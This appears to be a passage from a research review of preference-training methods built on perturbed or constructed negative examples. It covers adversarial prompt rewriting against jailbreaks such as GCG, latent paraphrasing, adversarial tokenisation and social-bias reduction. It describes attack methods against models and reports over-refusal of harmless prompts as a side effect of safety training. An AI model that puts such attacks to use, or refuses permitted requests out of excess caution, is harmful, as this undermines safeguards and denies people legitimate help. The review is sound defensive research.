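$$R(x') = \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x')}{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x')} - \alpha\log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x')}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x')}$$

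The variation with the highest score replaces the original prompt in an ordinary DPO pair, and the two responses stay the same. No gradient passes from the score to the words. The attacker also trains with DPO, using the variations as responses. The variation with the highest score is preferred and the one with the lowest is dispreferred, so a failed attack serves as a negative example for the attacker.

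With $\alpha = 1$, the score is the DPO margin divided by $-\beta$, and APL would pick the variation with the highest DPO loss. Wang and colleagues tried six settings, and this one worked worst. On 60 test prompts, GPT-4o judged the trained model's answer the more harmless one 65.0 percent of the time, compared with 83.3 percent for $\alpha = 0.2$. One reason may be that with $\alpha = 1$ every variation scores zero at the start of training, just as TPO's attack starts with no slope. The other four settings gave between 71.7 and 75.0 percent, without a clear trend. With 60 prompts, the standard error of each figure is about five or six points, so the peak at 0.2, the setting used for the main results, may be partly due to chance.

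Wang and colleagues trained Mistral-7B on the harmlessness part of HH-RLHF, a public dataset of human preferences. They compared APL with DPO, CAPO and two simpler versions of their own method. The last column below comes from XS-Test, a set of 250 harmless prompts designed to reveal excessive caution.

| Training | Harmful requests answered, no attack | GCG success rate | Harmless prompts refused |
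|---|---|---|---|
| None | 56.3% | 67.5% | 20.0% |
| CAPO | 33.8% | 53.8% | 28.7% |
| DPO | 32.5% | 58.8% | 29.3% |
| APL, attacker left untrained | 31.3% | 55.0% | 31.6% |
| APL, variations scored by a reward model | 22.5% | 48.8% | 38.4% |
| APL | 11.3% | 41.3% | 40.9% |

APL gave the lowest success rates in this table, but it also doubled the share of harmless prompts that the model refused. Across the methods, the fewer harmful requests a model answers (first column), the more harmless ones it refuses (last column). Some of APL's robustness may just be greater caution. The design could contribute to this, because the score doesn't test whether a variation still asks for the same thing. If the attacker turns a harmful request into a harmless one, the pair still marks the refusal as preferred. This is like a false negative, except that the error is in the prompt instead of the response.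 Scores on MT-Bench changed little, from 6.78 to 6.59.

CAPO, which follows the gradient, had no visible advantage over the version of APL whose variations were written by an untrained attacker. The two were within about three points of each other on all four attacks that Wang and colleagues tried. The untrained attacker is not quite a random control, since APL may still have chosen the most effective of its eight variations. Training the attacker made a much larger difference.

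CAPO also performed far less well than in its developers' experiments. It lowered GCG's success rate by only five points compared with DPO, and on Llama-3-8B it raised the rate from 16.3 percent before training to 23.2 percent. This comparison was run by developers of a competing method, who may not have tuned CAPO as carefully. The data also differed. Xhonneux and colleagues took both training and test requests from HarmBench and used one fixed refusal as the safe response, while HH-RLHF has varied responses and comes from a different source. CAPO's large gains may therefore depend on training data that closely match the test.

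### Paraphrases in the hidden states

Wording also affects answers to ordinary requests. RobustAlpaca is a benchmark of 100 requests with ten paraphrases each. Fu and Barez (2025), in *Same Question, Different Words*, found that when Llama-2-13b-chat answered one paraphrase especially badly, that paraphrase tended to lie further from the original request in the model's hidden states. The correlation between this distance and the drop in quality was modest, at 0.36. Their method, latent adversarial paraphrasing (LAP), imitates such paraphrases by adding a vector $\delta$ to the hidden states at one layer:

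$$\max_{\delta}\; \|\delta\| \quad \text{subject to} \quad |J_\delta - J_0| \le \epsilon$$

$J_0$ is the loss on the correct response without the perturbation, and $J_\delta$ is the loss with it. FGSM fixes the size of the perturbation and raises the loss as far as it can. LAP instead limits the change in the loss and makes the perturbation as large as it can, on the assumption that a paraphrase leaves the loss about the same. The model then trains to give the correct response despite the perturbation.

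LAP should mostly move the hidden states at right angles to the gradient, because the loss does not change in those directions to first order. Random noise also points mostly in those directions, as Miyato and colleagues pointed out, so it could be a closer substitute for LAP than for an ordinary attack. A run with noise would therefore be especially useful, but the main experiments do not include one.

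LAP involves no negative examples. It acts during supervised training on preferred responses, and ordinary DPO follows with nothing perturbed. Fu and Barez measured how often GPT-4o-mini preferred the answers of Llama-3-8B to GPT-4's:

| Training | Original request | Best paraphrase | Worst paraphrase | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised training, then DPO | 23.0% | 61.0% | 4.8% | 24.6% |
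| LAP, then DPO | 23.2% | 71.2% | 5.1% | 31.5% |

The average win rate rose by 6.9 points, but the win rate for the worst paraphrase, which LAP was meant to improve, rose by only 0.3. The win rate for the best paraphrase rose most, so the gap between best and worst widened from 56 to 66 points. Even the average gain is uncertain. Before DPO, LAP's advantage over supervised training on the same model was only 0.1 points, and the paper gives LAP's average without DPO as 15.5 percent in one table and 17.9 percent in another.

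### Removing words and varying tokens at random

Deleting words from a text is the nearest equivalent to cropping or masking an image. Li, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Self-supervised Preference Optimization*, compared random deletions with deletions of key content. Their method uses RAKE, a simple program that finds the phrases carrying most of a text's content, and removes one to five of them from the model's output. A small classifier then predicts how many phrases are missing from the hidden states of the remaining words. Training adds the classifier's loss, with a weight of 0.1, to the DPO loss.

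Li and colleagues acknowledge that the deletions can make a text incoherent. They use the shortened texts only for this side task, not as rejected responses. The task should teach the model that response quality is a matter of degree. The comparison is therefore evidence about targeting in general, and only indirectly about how to make a negative example.

Li and colleagues trained LLaMA-7B to summarise Reddit posts and had GPT-4 compare its summaries with human-written ones. Its summaries won 81.0 percent of comparisons after DPO, 81.6 percent with random deletions and 83.6 percent with deletions of key content. If GPT-4 judged 500 summaries from each model, the standard error of the difference between random and targeted deletion would be about 2.4 points, larger than the 2.0-point difference.

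The choice of program mattered as much as targeting itself. With YAKE, another keyword extractor, the win rate was 81.6 percent, the same as with random deletions. With PositionRank it was 80.8 percent, slightly lower than DPO alone, which Li and colleagues attribute to PositionRank picking scattered, incoherent phrases. Targeting helped only when the program picked the right content. None of these programs uses the model's gradient.

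In another of their tests, removing one, two and then three key phrases lowered a reward model's scores for preferred responses but raised its scores for dispreferred ones, probably because the deletions also removed what was wrong with them. This suggests that deletion could produce usable negatives only from good answers. But a good answer with a phrase missing still shares most of its words with the original, and training on such similar pairs risks likelihood displacement.

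Random variation can also help without changing any words. A tokeniser normally splits a text in one fixed way, but most words can be split in several ways. "Unhappy" might be one token or two, "un" and "happy". Adversarial tokenisation changes a model's behaviour by choosing an unusual split of the same text. Researchers reported in 2026 that stochastic tokenisation, which varies the splits at random during training, makes models more robust to such attacks.

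Random changes thus gave protection against deliberately chosen ones, whereas pixel noise did not in Goodfellow and colleagues' experiment. This is probably because random and adversarial splits are the same kind of input. Neither changes the words, so the correct response stays the same. Stochastic tokenisation is therefore a form of augmentation, like the noisy diagrams in *NoisyRollout*, and there would be no reason to treat an answer to the altered input as a negative example.

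## Does it reduce social stereotypes and other learned biases?

Developers have reduced stereotyping in models by training on preference pairs in which the rejected response is the more biased one. They sampled the rejected responses or had another model write them, rather than perturbing an input. No published study appears to have trained a model on negatives made by perturbation and then measured social bias against a random control. The closest evidence on gradient-based methods comes from prefixes found by gradient search, which steer a model without training it, and from embedding attacks used to train a logic classifier.

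### Social bias, content bias and language priors

Social bias is a difference in how a model treats groups of people. *ROBBIE* (Esiobu, Tan and colleagues, 2023) compares how often a model writes something toxic or disrespectful about each group with how often it does so overall. By this measure, a model that is equally toxic about every group is not biased.

Content bias is a reasoning fault in which a model judges an argument by whether its conclusion is believable. Shaikh, Naqi and colleagues (2026), in *HABIB_TAZ at SemEval-2026 Task 11*, give examples of the two errors this causes. If all dogs have fur and some pets have fur, it does not follow that some pets are dogs, but a model with content bias tends to accept the argument because some pets are dogs. If all birds can swim and eagles are birds, it does follow that eagles can swim, but the model tends to reject the argument because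 eagles are poor swimmers.

Reliance on the language prior can overlap with social bias. A model that calls a nurse in a blurred photograph "she" is guessing from its text training and repeating a stereotype. But describing a fork that isn't on a dinner table involves no stereotype, so a drop in invented objects is weak evidence of how a model treats people.

### Rejecting the most stereotyped response

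In *BiasFilter*, Cheng, Chen and colleagues (2025) collected responses from five language models to each of 6,000 prompts about age, gender, race and religion. GPT-4 scored the responses for stereotyping. For each prompt, they used the lowest-scoring response as the chosen one and the highest-scoring as the rejected one. They then had GPT-4 score both again and kept only pairs whose scores differed by at least 15 points. Human annotators checked the remaining pairs, which left 4,195. Most of the perturbation methods described earlier don't check that the rejected response is worse.

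BiasFilter leaves the original model unchanged. DPO trains a separate model on the pairs, and that model's log-ratios serve as a fairness score. The original model generates up to eight candidate continuations of 128 tokens, the filter keeps the four with the best scores, and the process repeats.

On CEB, a benchmark of prompts about social groups, the filter lowered Llama-3-8B's bias score from 16.5 to 10.5 when the model continued a text, and from 17.1 to 14.7 in conversation (averages over the four kinds of group). GPT-4 assigned these scores too, so the filter may partly have learned what GPT-4 labels as a stereotype. Scores from a separate classifier, which rates how favourably a text presents a group, improved in seven of the eight comparisons.

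An earlier method, BiasDPO, trains the model itself on hand-made pairs and had mixed results in the same tests. It raised Llama-3-8B's score on continuations to 17.9 but lowered Qwen2.5-14B's from 20.0 to 16.5, close to BiasFilter's 15.9.

Cheng, Chen and colleagues checked that the filtered text stayed fluent and varied, but they did not check whether it stayed true. The model cannot lose knowledge, because its parameters don't change, but the filter could still discard a correct continuation in favour of a vaguer one.

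### Having another model write the negative

A developer can also ask a model to write the biased response. Cheng, Zan and colleagues (2025), in *Detection, Classification, and Mitigation of Gender Bias in Large Language Models*, trained Qwen2.5-7B to rewrite Chinese sentences without their gender bias. People wrote the chosen responses, and GPT-4 wrote three kinds of rejected response: some kept the bias and the meaning, some removed the bias but distorted the meaning, and some kept the bias and distorted the meaning. Rejecting the second kind should stop the model from removing bias by changing what a sentence means.

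The method scored 0.286 on BLEU, which measures word overlap with human rewrites, compared with 0.248 for supervised training alone. But BLEU is a poor measure of bias, because if the human editor changed one word of a long sentence, a rewrite that keeps the offending word still overlaps almost completely with the editor's version.

Feng, An and colleagues (2025), in *C2PO*, apply the idea to reasoning. GPT-4o writes a sound chain of reasoning as the chosen response. For the rejected one, a model rewrites the chain with the stereotype switched on, for instance by assuming that the doctor is male. The rejected chain should therefore differ from the chosen one mainly in the fault that training is meant to remove. For each pair, the loss is

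$$-\lambda\log\sigma(\Delta S) + (1-\lambda)\big[\max(0,\,\delta-\Delta S)\big]^2$$

Here the margin $\Delta S$ is the difference between the chosen and rejected chains' average log-probabilities per token (chosen minus rejected), multiplied by a constant. The first term resembles DPO without a reference model. The second encourages a larger margin until it reaches $\delta$. With $\delta = 2$, $\lambda = 0.5$ and a margin of 1, the first term has a slope of 0.13 and the second has a slope of 1.0.

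On BBQ, a set of questions about people from different social groups, LLaMA-2-13B answered 97.5 percent correctly after C2PO and 50.4 percent after DPO. Its bias score, which sums the differences in error rates between groups, was 3.6 after C2PO and 5.6 after DPO. But some of the 15,388 training examples came from BBQ, and C2PO's results were weaker on two benchmarks absent from the training data. On WinoBias, which tests whether a model links pronouns to occupations by stereotype, C2PO scored 49.6 percent and every other training method scored between 48 and 51 percent, about the same as guessing between two answers. On StereoSet, C2PO scored 67.2 percent, DPO 41.8, and CPO, another preference loss, 64.0. If all the methods trained on the same pairs, much of C2PO's lead over DPO comes from the loss rather than the negatives.

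### Constructed negatives in a contrastive loss

In *Paying Alignment Tax with Contrastive Learning*, Korkmaz, Nair and colleagues (2025) tried to make summaries of Reddit posts less toxic without making them less accurate. They made additional good summaries by translating existing ones into German, French or Spanish and back. They made bad ones by having a small model rewrite summaries as insults, taking GPT-2's least probable outputs, and using a program to swap or replace names and numbers. For example, one summary says that a wrestler took 30 dollars from an eight-year-old, and the program changes the amount to 40. Only about 23 percent of the bad summaries contained potentially toxic text, so most of them train the model to be accurate.

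Their loss adds a contrastive term to ordinary supervised training:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{ce}} + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{cl}}, \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{cl}} = -\frac{w}{|P|}\sum_{(i,j)\in P}\log\frac{\exp(r_i^\top r_j/\tau)}{\sum_k \exp(r_i^\top r_k/\tau)}$$

$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ce}}$ is the supervised loss, $r_i$ is a vector that represents summary $i$, and $P$ contains the pairs of good summaries. The weight $w$ is 1.5 if the batch contains toxic text and 1 otherwise, $\alpha$ is 4 and $\tau$ is 1. If two good summaries have a similarity of 0.9 and two bad ones each have a similarity of 0.5 to the first, the contrastive term is about 0.85. It falls to 0.40 if training pushes the bad ones to −0.5. This loss moves the model's internal vectors for good and bad summaries apart, whereas DPO lowers the probability of the bad text. Each vector averages only the tokens of named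 entities, which suits improving accuracy better than avoiding insults.

The table compares the method with counterfactual data augmentation (CDA), which trains on text in which group terms, in this case gender terms, have been swapped. Automatic classifiers produced the toxicity and faithfulness scores.

| Model | Toxicity, before | CDA | Contrastive | Faithfulness, before | CDA | Contrastive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
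| GPT-2 | 0.048 | 0.007 | 0.041 | 0.118 | 0.061 | 0.136 |
| Phi-2 | 0.067 | 0.018 | 0.053 | 0.044 | 0.035 | 0.239 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.083 | 0.021 | 0.068 | 0.040 | 0.035 | 0.325 |

The contrastive method improved both scores on all three models, though CDA reduced toxicity far more. Some of CDA's advantage may come from failing to write summaries, since the CDA versions of Phi-2 wrote none for one toxic post.

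The large gains in faithfulness may come mostly from learning to summarise, since the contrastive models were trained on this task, while the untrained models often copied the post instead. Korkmaz and colleagues did not run supervised training without the contrastive term, which would have settled this question. When they varied $\alpha$ on GPT-2, faithfulness was 0.086 at $\alpha = 1$, lower than before training, and 0.136 at $\alpha = 4$, so the contrastive term seems to contribute. At $\alpha = 8$ and $\alpha = 16$, toxicity rose above its starting level. None of these figures measures social bias, because the classifier scores toxicity without comparing groups.

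### What swapping a group term gains and gives up

Swapping "she" for "he", or one religion for another, is a targeted perturbation, but a person chooses the target by its meaning, without using a gradient. The method is older than DPO. In *Perturbation Augmentation for Fairer NLP*, Qian, Ross and colleagues (2022) trained a model to make such changes and found that language models trained on the altered text were typically fairer, with no loss on other tasks. In *Exploring and Mitigating Gender Bias in Encoder-Based Transformer Models* (2025), further training on gender-balanced text cut BERT-base's bias score for "he" and "she" from 1.27 to 0.08.

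Korkmaz and colleagues found larger declines on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. After CDA with racial terms, the share of Llama-2-7B's answers that a judge model rated truthful fell from 80.4 to 39.5 percent. It fell to 43.9 percent with religious terms and to 75.5 percent with gender terms. However, word overlap with the reference answers rose from 0.29 to 0.52 after the racial swaps, and multiple-choice accuracy hardly changed. For GPT-2, gender swaps raised the share rated truthful from 35.4 to 50.0 percent.

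The models' knowledge declined less. On MMLU-Pro, a broad test of academic subjects, CDA lowered Phi-2's accuracy from 24.6 percent to about 23 percent and changed Llama-2's by less than half a point. Phi-2's largest loss was in economics, where accuracy fell from 28.2 to 22.2 percent with gender swaps. Korkmaz and colleagues did not run their contrastive models on either benchmark, so it is unknown whether their method avoids these losses.

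Swaps are useful because the developer knows exactly what has changed and can usually say what the right answer should be. Replacing a woman with a man in a question about a job reference should leave the answer the same, but in a question about symptoms of pregnancy the answer may need to change. *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026) therefore labels about 2,500 pairs of prompts by whether the group affects what a correct response requires. Its method then equalises the expected rewards across counterfactual versions of a prompt during reinforcement learning.

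Swaps cover only the groups and words that someone thought to list. They aren't chosen to target the inputs on which a particular model is most biased, and a name, a dialect or a combination of traits may also trigger bias. A gradient search could cover a wider range of inputs, but nothing restricts it to changes that concern groups. For example, it might lower the probability of a fair answer by making the model misread the person's occupation.

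A swap doesn't produce a negative example by itself. "The nurse checked her notes" and "the nurse checked his notes" are equally good sentences. If a developer always marked the first as rejected, DPO would teach the model that nurses are men. CDA avoids this by augmenting the data with both versions as good examples. Getting a negative requires either judging which response is worse, as GPT-4 does for BiasFilter, or writing the stereotype into the response, as Feng and colleagues do.

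### Prefixes found by gradient search

In adversarial triggering, a gradient-based search finds a string of tokens that steers a model's output when placed before the prompt. The technique began as an attack, but researchers have also used it to reduce bias. Esiobu and colleagues tested it and another method, self-debiasing, on GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters. Self-debiasing lowers the probability of words that the model would use in biased text and needs no gradient.

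Their BiasScore is the percentage of groups for which they could not rule out a rate of negative output above the overall rate. The other columns give the overall rate of toxic or disrespectful output. Lower is better in every column.

| Prompts | Negative output, unaided | Trigger | Self-debiasing | BiasScore, unaided | Trigger | Self-debiasing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BOLD | 0.35% | 0.46% | 0.10% | 72.0 | 68.0 | 44.0 |
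| ToxiGen | 11.9% | 17.2% | 6.3% | 71.4 | 57.1 | 64.3 |
| AdvPromptSet | 17.7% | 17.0% | 10.4% | 75.0 | 75.0 | 70.8 |
| Regard | 25.1% | 18.2% | 18.5% | 66.7 | 50.0 | 66.7 |
| HolisticBiasR | 18.5% | 20.1% | 13.9% | 66.8 | 61.1 | 64.0 |

The trigger lowered BiasScore on four of the five sets, though only slightly on three of them, and human raters also found it effective. The possible scores suggest that Regard covers six groups, ToxiGen 14 and BOLD 25, so the trigger moved one group below the bias threshold on Regard, two on ToxiGen and one on BOLD. HolisticBiasR covers hundreds of groups, so its 5.7-point drop is better evidence.

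On ToxiGen, BiasScore fell while toxic output rose by almost half. The score compares each group with the overall rate, so it can improve even when output gets worse for every group. Self-debiasing reduced negative output on every set and did better than the trigger on four of them.

Esiobu and colleagues did not test a random prefix of the same length, which might also have changed the output. They added the trigger to the input at inference and did not use it to generate rejected responses. Their experiment shows that gradient-based search can find text that affects social bias, but not that such text would help in preference training.

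### An embedding attack against content bias

Shaikh and colleagues trained classifiers to decide whether an argument is valid, in a competition that penalised content bias. One version used FreeLB, which perturbs the word embeddings over several gradient steps and trains the classifier to still give the right answer. Another used a consistency loss, the KL divergence between the classifier's outputs for a simply worded argument and the same argument in more complicated words. Both versions also gave extra weight to the kinds of argument with the highest loss and penalised differences in confidence between believable and unbelievable conclusions.

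These are the results for English arguments with irrelevant premises added:

| Training | Accuracy | Content bias | Ranking score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 98.95% | 2.13 | 45.99 |
| Extra weights and penalty only | 97.89% | 4.26 | 36.42 |
| With a simpler consistency loss | 97.89% | 2.20 | 45.03 |
| With the simpler loss and the embedding attack | 99.47% | 1.06 | 57.53 |
| With the KL consistency loss | 99.47% | 1.06 | 57.53 |

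The attack and the KL loss gave identical scores. Shaikh and colleagues kept the KL loss for their larger model because FreeLB needs several forward passes for each input.

The ranking scores make the result look more informative than it is. All the accuracies are consistent with a test set of 190 arguments. If that was its size, the two best versions each made one mistake, ordinary training made two, and the version with the simpler consistency loss made four. The ranking score, which was 100 for a larger model with no mistakes, magnifies such differences. The attack may therefore have corrected only three arguments, and rewording may have worked equally well by chance. The experiment also had no random-noise control and used no preference pairs.

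### The missing experiment

In *Adversarial Examples Generation for Reducing Implicit Gender Bias in Pre-trained Models*, Ye, Xu and colleagues (2021) used filtering rules, without gradients, to collect 602 sentences that assume a person's gender, such as one that refers to an unnamed fighter as "his". Despite the paper's title, they left the question of whether these examples reduce bias to future work. *DeepBias* (2026) uses a vision-language model's own responses to evolve test cases that expose its social biases. It is an evaluation method, but a developer could use the biased responses it produces as rejected examples.

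Perturbing images might reduce some stereotypes. If a photograph of a doctor is too damaged to show the person clearly, a model is likely to guess the doctor's gender from its text training. MBPO or BPO would then use that guess as the rejected answer for the clear photograph. This trains the model to use what the photograph shows when the guess is wrong, but if the stereotype happens to match the photograph, the rejected answer is correct and therefore a false negative. Many stereotypes concern qualities that no photograph shows, such as honesty or competence, so better use of the image would not correct them.

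A direct test would be to train one model on negatives from attacked images and another on negatives from images with enough noise to cause as many wrong answers as the attack. Both models would then answer questions about people from different groups, and the comparison would need to cover differences between groups as well as overall accuracy.
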